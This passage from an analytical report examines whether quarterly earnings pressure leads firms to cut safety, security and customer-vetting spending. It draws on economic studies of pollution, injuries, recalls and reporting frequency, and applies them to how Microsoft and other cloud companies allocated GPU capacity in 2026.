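The researchers found no similar increase in sulphur dioxide, ozone or lead. State agencies track these pollutants through more than 4,000 monitoring stations, which supply hourly or daily readings, and firms that break the limits can face sanctions. For most other toxins in the study, plants report their own annual totals by 30 June of the following year. They can face penalties for false reports, but not for lawful releases.

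Real-time monitoring may have prevented the increase, but the closely monitored pollutants are also more dangerous and subject to stricter limits, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of penalties. The results for ozone and lead are less certain because fewer plants release these pollutants.

Evidence from China suggests that penalties affect whether companies pollute more when they meet forecasts. Liu and co-authors found in 2021 that companies owned by the central government emitted more sulphur dioxide when they met forecasts, while private companies and those controlled by local governments did not. They attribute this difference to central ownership protecting companies from local environmental enforcement.

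In the US study, firms with good environmental ratings polluted less on average, but increased their releases more than other firms when they just met a forecast. Within a single company, the increases tended to occur at plants with better records. Thomas and co-authors suggest that a good record gives a firm room to pollute more, because the firm is further from its legal limits and the public is more likely to forgive a bad year. If the same applies to AI infrastructure, a cloud company's strong safety reputation would be a poor guide to what it does in a difficult quarter.

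### When analysts improve safety

Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2022), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that firms followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, even though analysts set the forecasts that put managers under pressure. Analysts based near a site made more difference than distant ones. The relationship was stronger at firms with weak internal governance and in industries with few union members. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts covered the company.

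Analysts may prefer to cover well-run firms, which would explain the lower injury rates even if analyst monitoring had no effect. Jing, Keasey and colleagues (2023), in *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Environmental Policies*, addressed this problem by studying two events that reduced coverage for reasons unrelated to the firms. Such studies often use brokerage mergers or closures, which leave a company with fewer analysts regardless of how well it is run. After coverage fell, toxic emissions rose, analysts asked fewer environmental questions on calls, and companies invested less in controlling pollution. The effect was stronger at firms that had few analysts to begin with and where environmental regulators watched less closely.

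These findings are compatible with the studies of firms that barely meet forecasts. Analysts publish targets but also ask questions, and the number of analysts covering a firm is a poor indicator of how close it is to missing its target in a particular year. A company might benefit from their scrutiny in most years and still cut corners when it is a cent short of the forecast.

The benefit of analyst coverage depends on what analysts ask about, and none of the first four analysts on Microsoft's July 2026 call asked about safety. If more analysts covered a company but asked similar questions, they could add to the pressure for growth without examining how the company vets its customers.

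### How strong is the case for cause and effect?

Studies of firms that barely meet forecasts resemble a research method that compares people just above and just below a cut-off, such as students who barely passed or barely failed an exam. That method works when people cannot control which side they land on, but managers can, and the theory being tested assumes that they do. Firms just above the forecast may therefore have more flexible budgets or more determined managers than firms just below it.

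Comparing a firm with itself over time removes permanent differences between firms, but not temporary ones. Cohn and Wardlaw found in 2016 that injury rates were higher at firms with cash-flow problems or rising debt. Such a firm might cut safety spending to satisfy its lenders and barely meet the forecast as a side effect. Under the signalling theory of Aghamolla and colleagues, healthy firms with temporarily depressed share prices may be overrepresented among those that barely meet forecasts.

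The increase in pollution appeared only among firms that beat their forecasts by two cents or less. Deliberate cuts explain that pattern better than reverse causation, in which the problem that raised pollution also happened to save money. For example, if a scrubber broke down and the plant took months to repair it, the company could save enough to end up a cent above its forecast by accident. But accidental savings would also push some firms well past their forecasts. Thomas and co-authors acknowledge that they had no direct data on pollution-control spending, so the cuts remain an inference.

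The pollution study also used annual forecasts and annual emissions. It supports the claim that earnings targets affect behaviour, but it cannot show whether quarterly reporting worsens the effect. Researchers need to study firms whose reporting schedule changed to find that out.

The overall effect is modest. If 12% of firm-years involve 15% more pollution, and these firms are otherwise typical, total pollution rises by about 1.8%. Ordinary differences between industries and plants are far larger. Still, 12% more injuries is serious for the workers involved, and the effect at the firms that made cuts is probably larger than the group average.

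### Product recalls and data breaches

Product faults resemble the risks of chips and cloud services more than factory injuries do. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* that firms suspected of changing their operations to meet earnings targets had more product recalls. The effect was stronger when managers had more to gain from managing earnings, and the firms' later performance suffered. This suggests that the firms only deferred some of the cost.

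Recalls are an imperfect measure of quality, because a company can delay or try to avoid one. Managers may also know about a defect months before they announce a recall, and some might cut other spending in the meantime to prepare for the expense. The defect would then have caused the earnings management.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker effect where customers had more power. A hyperscaler can demand thorough testing of the chips it buys, whereas a small business renting a server usually cannot. The effect was also weaker at firms with more growth opportunities, a group that includes much of the AI infrastructure industry in 2026. The risk could therefore increase if growth slows.

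Most of the available research on data breaches addresses a different question. *Earnings management in firms with data security breaches* (2019) found that breached companies were more likely than similar companies to manage earnings by cutting discretionary spending, but no more likely to do so through accounting choices. He, Huangfu and Walton (2022), in *Cybersecurity Breaches in the Supply Chain and Earnings Management*, found that firms also changed their operations after a breach at a customer or supplier, and that they responded more strongly when the customer was the victim.

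Both studies examine earnings management as a response to a breach. Neither tests whether a firm that barely met its forecast was more likely to suffer a breach later. Breaches and earnings management could reinforce each other if a breach led to budget cuts that left the company more exposed to the next attack, but this remains a hypothesis.

A direct test would be difficult. Attackers may exploit a weakness years after the budget cut that caused it, and the company may not notice for months. Companies also influence when the public finds out. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* notes that US listed companies must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company makes that decision itself and may have reasons to manipulate information about the incident to gain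 time. Breach records therefore have the same flaw as the toxic-release reports, since the firm under pressure supplies the data.

### What carries over to AI infrastructure

Customer vetting and security staffing are the closest parallel to the pollution controls in the US study. Both are largely running costs that managers can cut quickly and out of public view, and much of the resulting harm falls on other people. A company that needs another cent of earnings per share could leave vetting jobs unfilled, just as a factory could run its scrubbers less.

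Vetting can also block a sale, unlike pollution control, so a sales team trying to close deals before the quarter ends has a reason to hurry the checks. Almost two thirds of the technology firms in the 2003 survey said they might give customers incentives to buy more before the quarter ended. The survey did not cover whether companies relax their vetting.

There is less evidence about the other decisions. None of these studies measured how a company divides its chips between safety testing and paying customers, or whether it charges extra for security features. On release timing, the survey could imply either delays or early launches. More than half of the listed firms might delay a project to save money in the current quarter, but the same pressure could lead a company to launch a product early if it is ready to sell and would bring in revenue.

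Percentages such as 12% or 15% are also not a reliable guide to the risk of serious misuse of rented computing power. Researchers can calculate an average for injuries and chemical releases because these happen every year at thousands of sites. Serious misuse of computing power is rarer, and a single case could outweigh many minor ones.

A study of hyperscalers would do better to define a narrow beat as a percentage of expected earnings than as a fixed number of cents. Two cents is about 1% of the $1.90 forecast in the survey question, but 0.4% of what Microsoft earned per share in its September 2026 quarter. Few of Microsoft's results would fall within such a narrow band by chance. The study would also need several years of records on matters such as staffing, rejected customers and the time taken to fix security flaws.

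## Natural experiments on reporting frequency and stock-market listing

Every listed US firm now reports quarterly, so comparing them cannot show the effects of quarterly reporting. Economists have used natural experiments, in which an outside change, such as a new law, helps separate cause from coincidence. Some studies follow firms that a regulator forced to report more often, and others compare listed firms with private ones. They measured investment, innovation and financial performance. None measured safety, so they can test whether market pressure changes managers' decisions, but not whether it weakens customer vetting or testing.

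Many of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed at firms affected by a new rule, then subtract the change at similar unaffected firms. Suppose a regulator makes some firms switch from annual to quarterly reports, while others already report quarterly. The invented figures below give each group's yearly investment as a share of its assets.

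| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that had to switch | 10% | 7% | −3 points |
| Firms that already reported quarterly | 8% | 7% | −1 point |

Investment fell by 3 points at the firms that changed their reporting frequency, but it also fell by 1 point at firms that did not, perhaps because the economy slowed. The estimated effect of the rule is therefore a fall of 2 points. This estimate is correct only if investment would have changed equally in both groups without the rule. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether investment in the two groups moved together in earlier years.

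### When US firms had to report more often

Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, applied this method to US firms between 1950 and 1970. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, required annual reports from 1934, half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970. Stock exchanges had their own rules. The New York Stock Exchange began pressing companies for quarterly reports in the 1920s, and the American Stock Exchange in 1962. Each change required some firms to report more often, while others already reported quarterly.

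Kraft and colleagues matched 545 firms that had to report more often with firms of similar size, in the same broad industry, that already reported quarterly. They compared up to five years before the change with up to five years after it. Relative to the comparison firms, capital expenditure fell by 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points of total assets a year, about a fifth of the 8.9% average. Yearly growth in fixed assets, after depreciation and disposals, fell by 1.5 points against an average of 4.8%. For a firm with the average $82 million in assets, the fall in capital expenditure comes to about $1.5 million a year.

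The two groups' investment had moved together in the two years before the change, and the later drop lasted for at least five years. But the affected firms had started out investing more and growing faster than the comparison firms, and the two groups became more alike afterwards, so the drop could simply reflect the end of a run of good years. When Kraft and colleagues also matched firms on their earlier investment, profits and growth opportunities, capital expenditure still fell by 1.8 points.

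The firms' sales growth also fell by about five percentage points relative to the comparison firms, and their return on assets was 1.4 points lower in the third to fifth years. If investment had fallen because closer scrutiny stopped managers from wasting money, as Jensen's argument about spare cash suggests it might, the firms would have produced as much as before with fewer assets. The cuts came mainly from industries where investments take longer to pay off. Investment in those industries fell by 2.5 to 3.2 points, depending on the measure, while the drop in other industries was too small to distinguish from zero.

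These results fit poorly with Bebchuk and Stole's theory of short-termism, which predicts that managers will overspend on projects that investors can see but cannot judge. Investors can see capital expenditure, yet the firms in this study spent less on it. Kraft and colleagues point instead to the model by Gigler and colleagues, in which investors who see early results may mistake a slow-starting project for a bad one.

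Frequent reporting had benefits too. In 2012 Fu, Kraft and Zhang found that it lowered the return that shareholders demanded by more than 0.6 percentage points. Cheaper capital should encourage investment, so if both findings are right, the pressure on managers was strong enough to outweigh that effect. Frequent reporting may also have reduced innovation. According to a Cato Institute article that favours less frequent reports, Renhui Fu and co-authors later estimated that a firm with patents received about two fewer patents, and 12 fewer citations from other firms' patents, when it reported more often.

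About three quarters of the 545 firms moved to quarterly reports. Most of these probably switched from half-yearly reporting, which had been compulsory since 1955. That is the reverse of the change US regulators are now considering. The firms were also small, and the changes happened decades ago. Kraft and colleagues argue that pressure from investors has grown since then, which would make their estimate a lower bound. They could not study research spending because more than 80% of their observations lacked a figure for it.

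### Why the UK result differs

A more recent change in the UK had no such effect. From 2007, under an EU directive, listed companies had to publish interim statements between their half-yearly reports. The UK dropped the requirement in November 2014. In *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2021) studied the rule's introduction and removal. They compared companies that had to begin issuing statements with companies that already did so by choice, and found that the introduction had virtually no effect on investment, measured by capital expenditure, research spending or intangible assets. Removing the rule also had virtually no effect.

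The most likely explanation is that the statements had to describe important events and the company's general financial position, but did not have to include sales or profits. Only about 4% of the newly covered companies gave both figures. Even among companies that had already reported quarterly by choice, the share that gave both fell from 52% in 2005 to 19% in 2010, probably because the regulator had made clear that a description was enough. A statement without a profit figure cannot show investors weak early results, so it should put little pressure on managers to avoid slow-starting projects.

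It is unclear from the data whether this explanation is right. Nallareddy and colleagues also found no effect among companies that published figures, but few of the newly covered companies published any, so the test could have missed a moderate change. UK companies also already tended to issue updates when something important happened, so the new rule may have changed little in practice. The financial crisis began at about the same time, but the result was the same when the researchers left out 2008 to 2010.

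The end of the rule is a weak test of less frequent reporting, because only 45 companies, or 9% of the sample, had stopped issuing the extra reports by October 2016, and they had chosen to stop. These companies were more likely to lose analyst coverage. That could matter for safety, since the studies of injuries and toxic emissions found fewer injuries and lower emissions at firms that more analysts followed.

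The European study by Jürgen Ernstberger and co-authors examined the same directive and linked quarterly reporting to more real earnings management. According to NC State's *Do We Need Mandatory Quarterly Reporting?*, long-term operating performance also declined. These results may be consistent with the UK finding. As Kraft and colleagues point out, a manager can postpone a training programme for scientists to reach a quarterly target without giving up any long-term project. Total investment would then hardly change.

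But Nallareddy and colleagues doubt the European result. The database behind it fills in missing quarterly figures by dividing up half-yearly ones, so a company that earned £10 million in half a year appears to have reported £5 million in each quarter. The study also compared firms in different countries, where other conditions may have differed. When Nallareddy and colleagues repeated the analysis for the UK, using reporting records they collected by hand, they found no increase in earnings management. This dispute matters more for safety than the findings on investment do, because cutting security staff is more like postponing training than like cancelling a factory.

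There is also some evidence that frequent reporting improves risk management. Balakrishnan and Ertan found in 2017 that more frequent reporting was associated with better loan portfolios at banks. Choosing borrowers resembles vetting customers, so frequent reporting might also lead a cloud company to vet its customers more carefully. However, a bank loses money when a borrower defaults, whereas a cloud company may lose nothing when a customer uses its servers to defraud someone else.

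### Investment at listed and private firms

A stock-market listing brings outside shareholders, a daily share price and cheaper capital as well as regular reports. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014) tried to measure the combined effect of these changes on investment. Private US firms rarely publish accounts, so the researchers used anonymous records that accounting firms had supplied to Sageworks, a data company. They matched each listed firm with a private firm of similar size in the same industry and followed the pairs from 2002 to 2011. On average, the listed firms added fixed assets worth 3.7% of their total assets each year, compared with 6.8% for the private firms.

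Private firms also responded more to new opportunities, which the researchers measured by sales growth. When a private firm's sales growth rose by 10 percentage points, its investment rose by about 1.2% of its assets, compared with about 0.3% at a listed firm.

Asker and colleagues found that listed and private firms were equally responsive where share prices did not react to earnings news, and that the gap widened as the reaction grew stronger. The gaps between listed and private firms could mean that private owners invest too much, but that would not obviously explain this pattern. Studies of executives' share awards also suggest that the share price influences investment decisions. Some of them found lower investment when managers were about to receive their shares.

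Some firms go public without raising new money for the business. They are a useful check on the effect of listing because only their ownership changes. These firms invested more, and responded more to opportunities, in the five years before they went public than afterwards.

The result on responsiveness does not hold for the largest listed companies. Few private firms are big enough to compare with them, and 71% of the listed firms in the matched sample came from the smallest tenth of listed companies. In a separate estimate by size, the largest tenth of listed firms increased investment by about 1.6% of assets for the same rise in sales growth, more than the private firms did. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia all belong in that group. AI clouds are also large compared with the typical listed firm in the data. Lambda's $1 billion loan for a single chip deal was more than twice the median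 listed firm's total assets of $392 million.

Asker and colleagues also had no data on research spending, and US tax returns, which do cover it, lead to a different conclusion. *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a study by Laura Kawano, Elena Patel, Nirupama Rao and three co-authors. It found that listed firms devoted 11 percentage points more of their investment to research and development than comparable private firms. The share going to research rose by an average of 17 points after firms went public, and fell sharply when firms left the stock market. Listed firms made 30% of the sales in the sample but did 60% of the research. Some of this work also leaves out the largest companies. *Do publicly-traded firms invest myopically?*, which uses tax returns for 2004 to 2014, concentrates on firms with assets between $1 million and $1 billion.

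Most research spending goes on wages, which usually reduce profit straight away. Yet listed firms do more research than private ones. They should do less if earnings pressure led managers to cut all such spending. Listing may not be the cause, since a firm that plans to expand its research may go public to pay for it. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to spend on the long term. They are less reassuring about spending on vetting and testing, which investors can seldom see.

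Access to capital may explain why the effect of listing varies between industries. Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard, in *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, found that listed natural-gas producers responded more strongly to new opportunities than private ones. In years of high gas prices, the average listed producer raised outside capital equal to 15% of its assets, compared with 6% when prices were low. Data centres, like shale-gas projects, need a lot of money before they earn anything. A listing could therefore help an AI cloud buy more chips even while it puts pressure on the company to cut running costs.

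### Innovation after a flotation

Comparing a firm's research before and after it goes public can be misleading, because firms may choose to go public just after a breakthrough, and their next inventions will probably be less impressive either way. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) addresses this problem by comparing US firms that went public with firms that applied to go public but withdrew. According to a Stanford business school article (Andrews, 2013), the sample was nearly 2,000 companies between 1985 and 2003.

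Firms that withdraw may still differ from those that go ahead. Bernstein therefore used how the Nasdaq share index moved in the two months after each application. If two similar software companies apply in the same year, one just before the index rises and the other just before it falls, the second is more likely to withdraw, for a reason unrelated to the quality of its research. If companies with unlucky timing go on to produce more original patents, staying private probably helped them. The method would fail if the index affected later research in some other way, but Bernstein found that Nasdaq returns at other times, when they could not influence the decision to go public, did not predict innovation.

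Going public reduced the number of citations a firm's patents received by about 40% over the following five years, but did not change the number of patents. Researchers use citations from later patents as a sign that an invention was new and important. Bernstein compared each patent with others from the same year and field of technology, so a move into a less-cited field would not explain the decline.

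Part of the decline came from the inventors. Andrews reports that they were about 18% more likely to leave if their company went public, and that the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The companies hired new inventors and bought other firms, and purchased patents made up almost a third of their portfolios in the five years after they went public. These patents were better than those the companies produced themselves.

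Earnings pressure is only one possible cause of the fall in innovation after a company lists. Going public can also make inventors rich enough to leave, and it gives the company money to sell its existing inventions. But innovation fell less at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board, which gives managers more protection from investors. This is some evidence for market pressure, although these companies may differ from others in other ways.

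Patent counts alone would not have shown the decline. Counts of safety work have the same weakness, because a company could run as many tests or customer checks as before but make each one less thorough.

### Kaplan's objection

Complaints about short-termism go back at least to 1936, when the economist John Maynard Keynes criticised professional investors for caring mainly about what the market would think a share was worth "three months or a year hence". Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 2017 that such warnings have had decades to come true and have not. If companies had kept giving up good long-term investments, their profits should have suffered by now and investors should expect little from their future, yet US corporate profits and share prices were high. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites Kaplan's observation that price-earnings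 ratios, which compare a company's share price with its yearly earnings per share, were at historic highs. Research spending had also reached a record.

But high profitability does not rule out underinvestment. Surveys have found that companies reject projects that don't return considerably more than the cost of capital. Suppose capital costs 10% a year and a firm can put $100 million into each of two projects, the first earning 20% and the second 13%. If it accepts both, it earns $33 million on $200 million, a return of 16.5%. If it accepts only the first, it earns $20 million on $100 million, a return of 20%. Accepting only the first looks more profitable, but it leaves shareholders with $10 million above the cost of capital instead of $13 million.

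This example explains high rates of return better than high total profits. High total profits could instead come from weak competition, which lets a company prosper despite poor decisions. High share prices could also reflect low interest rates, which make distant profits more valuable today even if investors do not expect those profits to grow faster. When Asker and colleagues wrote in 2014, the number of listed US companies had also more than halved since 1997, and those that remained may have been the ones best suited to a listing.

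Kaplan's argument is strongest against the claim that short-termism has badly damaged American business as a whole. It is weaker against the narrower findings of Kraft and colleagues, because the largest companies dominate national totals, and a one-fifth fall in capital expenditure at small companies could easily go unnoticed there.

The argument does not apply to externalities. A company that never pays for the harm it causes keeps the extra profit in later years too, so profits and share prices can stay high for several decades even if companies do a great deal of harm to outsiders.

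## Earnings calls and share prices: how cloud firms allocate capacity

A manager who needs more profit this quarter gains little by buying fewer chips, because the company spreads their cost over several years. Reassigning chips the company already owns can raise profit much more. Suppose a batch of chips adds $50 million in depreciation this quarter, and customers would pay $90 million a quarter to rent it. Cancelling the purchase would save $50 million, but moving the batch from a research team to customers would add almost $90 million, because the depreciation is the same whoever uses the chips.

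Earnings calls occasionally reveal how a cloud company allocates capacity. On Microsoft's call of 28 January 2026, Amy Hood, the finance chief, described the order in which the company hands out new chips and estimated how much this had slowed the growth of its Azure cloud business.

### The January 2026 call

Microsoft (2026) reported that Azure's revenue grew 39% in the quarter to December 2025 and that capital expenditure reached $37.5 billion. Adjusted earnings per share rose 24%, yet the shares fell in after-hours trading. In the first question on the earnings call, Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley suggested that the shares fell because capital expenditure was growing faster than investors had expected, Azure was growing perhaps a little more slowly, and investors doubted that the spending would pay off.

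Hood replied that investors were linking the spending too directly to Azure, which receives only some of the new chips. Microsoft first supplied its own products, mainly the Copilot assistant and the coding tool GitHub Copilot, then research and product development, and Azure's customers got the remainder. Hood said Azure's growth "would have been over 40" percent if Azure had received all the graphics processors (GPUs, the main chips for AI) that came online in the previous two quarters.

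The gap between 39% and "over 40" matters at Microsoft's scale. Azure earned over $100 billion in the year to June 2026, 41% more than the year before, according to Microsoft's July call. An average quarter in the earlier year was worth about $18 billion, so one percentage point of growth was worth about $180 million. That is close to the $190 million of pre-tax profit equivalent to two cents a share. If Microsoft had taken the chips from research, which earns nothing in the current quarter, one more point of Azure growth could have determined whether it met a forecast.

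A company that cared only about today's share price would have sent more chips to Azure, because investors were closely watching Azure's growth rate. Hood's answer is therefore some evidence against short-termism, but Copilot subscriptions also bring in money now, which weakens that evidence. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, defended the policy partly on commercial grounds, arguing that winning a Copilot customer matters as much as winning an Azure customer. Only the chips that went to research clearly reduced current income, and Hood did not say how many there were. Hood was also defending a result that had disappointed investors, and outsiders cannot check the estimate.

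Hood's answer may have reduced the pressure. In Stein's model, managers cut investment when investors cannot tell whether low earnings come from investment or from poor performance. Hood told investors that Azure's growth was lower partly because other teams had the chips, so they had less reason to blame weak demand. If investors believe such explanations, a company can protect its research without appearing to perform poorly.

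On the same call, however, Microsoft said it had made its machines more efficient, which allowed it to "reallocate some capacity to Azure that was monetized in the quarter". Azure's growth slightly exceeded expectations.

This could be ordinary good management. If better software lets Copilot serve the same users with fewer chips, it would be wasteful to leave the spare chips idle while customers wait. But research teams could presumably have used them too, and Microsoft gave at least some of them to Azure, the business whose growth rate is most closely watched. Hood did not say which teams had held the capacity before, or when in the quarter it moved. Evidence of earnings management would be a repeated pattern in which chips tended to move to Azure in the last weeks of quarters when growth was about to fall short, and return to other teams afterwards.

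The two statements are compatible if Microsoft plans the main allocation well ahead and sells whatever becomes available during the quarter. Safety work would then be fairly secure with a reserved share of the chips, but much less so if it relied on spare capacity.

### What happened in the following quarters

The next three calls followed a similar pattern. The table gives Azure's growth adjusted for exchange rates, an adjustment that lowers the January figure from 39% to 38%. The April figures come from Microsoft (2026), and the explanation for October comes from *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

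| Call | Azure growth in guidance | Azure growth reported | Capital expenditure | Microsoft's explanation for the extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Slightly below the result | 38% | $37.5bn | Efficiency gains freed capacity for Azure |
| April 2026 | 37–38% | 39% | $31.9bn | New capacity arrived earlier in the quarter |
| July 2026 | 39–40% | 43% | $41.0bn | Efficiency gains and faster installation |
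| October 2026 | About 45% | 48% | $45.2bn | Engineers freed capacity for Foundry, and prices were higher than expected |

Foundry is Microsoft's service for companies that build their own AI applications, so in all four quarters the extra capacity Microsoft described went at least partly to paying customers. This would be a sensible policy during a shortage, and cautious guidance would also help Azure beat its forecasts. Still, executives were clearly under pressure to turn new equipment into revenue quickly. Nadella told analysts in April that a data centre in Wisconsin had opened six weeks early, which let the company record revenue sooner. Hood said on the same call that, with so many orders waiting, the company had to focus on converting capital expenditure into revenue "as quickly as we can".

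Research does not seem to have lost computing power in absolute terms. On the January, April and July calls, Microsoft named computing power for research as one reason operating expenses had risen. In April, Hood also listed replacing old servers as a priority that competes with Azure for new equipment. Deferred maintenance was among the cuts that finance chiefs described to Graham and colleagues, so it is mildly reassuring that Microsoft still listed replacement as a priority. Without amounts, outsiders cannot tell whether research or server replacement received less than it needed.

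Staff numbers fell while spending on equipment rose. Microsoft had 2% fewer employees in June 2026 than a year earlier. In October it offered buyouts to roughly 60,000 people, about 27% of its workforce, as it shifted to AI, which Herrera says has put the company under pressure to cut costs. Theory predicts this combination, but AI tools may also let fewer people do the same work, and Microsoft said it wanted faster, more agile teams. The totals do not show whether security or testing teams shrank.

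### How investors reacted to AI spending

Microsoft's shares rose almost 6% after its October results, before the gain shrank to a little over 3%, 凤凰网 reported. Azure had grown faster than analysts expected, and cash spending on property and equipment was $39.4 billion, 14.3% below their forecast. In January, both growth and spending had disappointed investors, so the two reactions cannot show which mattered more to them.

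The lower spending in October was also partly unintended. Hood explained that some computing capacity from outside suppliers would arrive later than planned. To the extent that investors rewarded the lower spending, they were rewarding a delay that Microsoft's waiting customers are unlikely to have welcomed.

Alphabet is a better test because its shares fell after its second-quarter results even though its cloud business was growing rapidly. Meta's shares fell in October after the company said its capital expenditure could reach $145 billion in 2026. Herrera also reported that Meta's cash had turned negative, which probably refers to free cash flow. Meta uses most of its computing power itself, so it cannot point to a fast-growing cloud business to justify the expense.

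Both companies reported weak cash flow along with higher spending. Microsoft has promised to keep its free cash flow positive in the year to June 2027, which may have protected its shares. But the evidence is thin, because companies publish dozens of figures at once, and Alphabet's advertising business or Meta's other costs could also have influenced investors.

Amazon shows why profit alone can be misleading. On Microsoft's April call, Brent Thill of Jefferies observed that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all just reported higher profit margins, although many investors feared that AI would be very expensive. Margins can stay high while a company spends heavily because most of the depreciation comes later. Investors may react more harshly to the same level of spending at Oracle, which has borrowed heavily for its data centres and has less spare cash than the other hyperscalers.

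### Too little investment or too much?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, mostly on data centres, according to Herrera. Spending on this scale makes it hard to argue that quarterly reporting has made these companies unwilling to invest. Higher prices account for part of the total, though. In April, Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of the $190 billion it then planned to spend in 2026 to more expensive components.

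The spending only partly fits Bebchuk and Stole's model, in which managers overspend to impress investors. In 2026 investors often took high spending as a bad sign, but Microsoft's quarterly spending rose from $37.5 billion to $45.2 billion between the January and October reports. The company may have faced a real shortage or feared losing customers to rivals. Either explanation is more convincing than a wish to impress investors in the short term.

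Whether the spending is excessive depends on how long demand lasts. In January, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler pointed out that Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six years, while its contracted backlog had an average duration of only two and a half. Hood answered that the average includes many three-year software contracts, and that customers had already signed for most of the new GPUs for most of their useful lives. When Moerdler asked in July what would happen if the industry built too much, Hood said Microsoft could slow its purchases of processors, which make up most of the spending and have relatively short delivery times. Nadella added that everyone was reading about 1873, when a US railway boom ended in a financial panic.

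If demand fell, Microsoft could slow future chip purchases, but many of the chips it has already installed would stand idle. Overinvestment today could therefore weaken customer vetting later, if the company came under pressure to rent out the unused capacity.

Companies with record data-centre budgets could still be spending too little on testing, security staff or customer checks.

### Dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic

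Long contracts reassure investors only if the customers can pay. In January, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog, or about $281 billion. Much of this presumably reflects OpenAI's plan, described in 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026), to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. When Thill asked whether these orders would last, Hood pointed to the other 55%, which had grown by 28% in a year, and called it more diverse than most competitors' backlogs.

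Microsoft did not repeat OpenAI's share of its backlog in July, but its other figures imply a minimum of 32%. The backlog had grown by 84% in a year to $678 billion, so it was about $368 billion in mid-2025. Without OpenAI, it had grown by 25%. If none of the mid-2025 backlog came from OpenAI, the other customers' backlog grew from $368 billion to $460 billion, which leaves $218 billion for OpenAI. If OpenAI already had orders then, its share in July was higher than 32%. The share was probably lower than in January, because all the growth since April came from customers that do not develop leading AI models.

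OpenAI's share of Microsoft's current revenue has grown while its share of the backlog has shrunk. Microsoft's annual filing for the year to June 2026 shows $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*), about 7% of the company's total. In the following quarter OpenAI brought in $10 billion, about 11% of the total and more than Xbox or search advertising (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). One would expect both changes as a customer starts to use capacity it ordered earlier.

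These percentages depend heavily on what one counts. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) cites an estimate based on Microsoft's filings. Microsoft said that customers other than the leading model developers provided nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June. Both figures can be true because most cloud revenue does not come from AI. If OpenAI failed, Microsoft's AI business would suffer badly, but the company as a whole would survive. Microsoft would also have to collect what OpenAI owed it, $6.0 billion at the end of June, which is roughly its average quarterly revenue from OpenAI.

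Other cloud companies depend on the same few customers. Anthropic has committed at least $389.9 billion to suppliers including Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and SpaceX's AI business, according to Herrera. If Anthropic could not pay, several suppliers would have unused machines at the same time and would compete to fill them, which is when careful vetting costs the most.

A large customer can also be hard to discipline. Suppose Microsoft wanted to suspend OpenAI's access for a week over a serious safety problem. At $10 billion a quarter, about $770 million of revenue would be at risk, while most of Microsoft's costs would continue. That revenue is four times the profit behind a two-cent difference in earnings per share. A small customer with the same problem would be much less protected from suspension.

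But OpenAI also needs Microsoft, particularly while computing power is scarce. A supplier that works closely with a customer for years should learn more about what that customer does. Large AI developers can also insist on reliable, secure servers, though their influence protects the public only where the public's interests match their own.

Microsoft supplies OpenAI and Anthropic and also owns stakes in both. It receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030 and can use OpenAI's models without paying royalties until 2032. If OpenAI delayed a product for more testing, Microsoft could lose part of that revenue share and some demand for Azure. The investments also affect Microsoft's reported profit far more than trimming a safety budget could. In the June quarter, a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic stake, together with smaller one-off items, added 27 cents to earnings per share compared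 with guidance.

### Computing power for safety work

Safety researchers need chips to train small models for studying how dangerous behaviour arises, and testers need them to run a new model thousands of times before release to look for faults. After release, a company may use a second model to check conversations for misuse, which also takes chips. Under Microsoft's order of priority, safety work on its own models would mostly fall under research and product development, where it competes for chips with work on the next model or feature.

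Setting aside GPUs for safety testing need not cost a large cloud company much. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU per hour, renting out 1,000 GPUs for a quarter would bring in about $6.6 million, which is less than a tenth of a cent per Microsoft share. A company that owns 20,000 GPUs would lose 5% of its rentable capacity by setting aside the same number. Company-wide earnings pressure is therefore a poor explanation for a small testing budget at a hyperscaler, and targets for individual teams seem a more likely cause.

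In January, Nadella said the key measure Microsoft was trying to improve was "tokens per watt per dollar". Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads or writes, so the measure is the output the company gets from its electricity and money. If a safety check added 5% to the computing power needed for each answer, the same machines would produce almost 5% fewer answers. A team that Microsoft judged on this measure alone would then have a reason to weaken the check, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. Microsoft may have other targets that prevent this, but the calls did not cover them.

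Some customers will pay for protection. Nadella listed AI safety among the services that companies need when they build agents, and by July Microsoft's compliance software had audited more than 50 billion Copilot interactions. Pressure for revenue can support safety work that is sold as a product, although charging separately for protections such as security logs creates other problems. Customers have less reason to pay for research that mainly protects other people.

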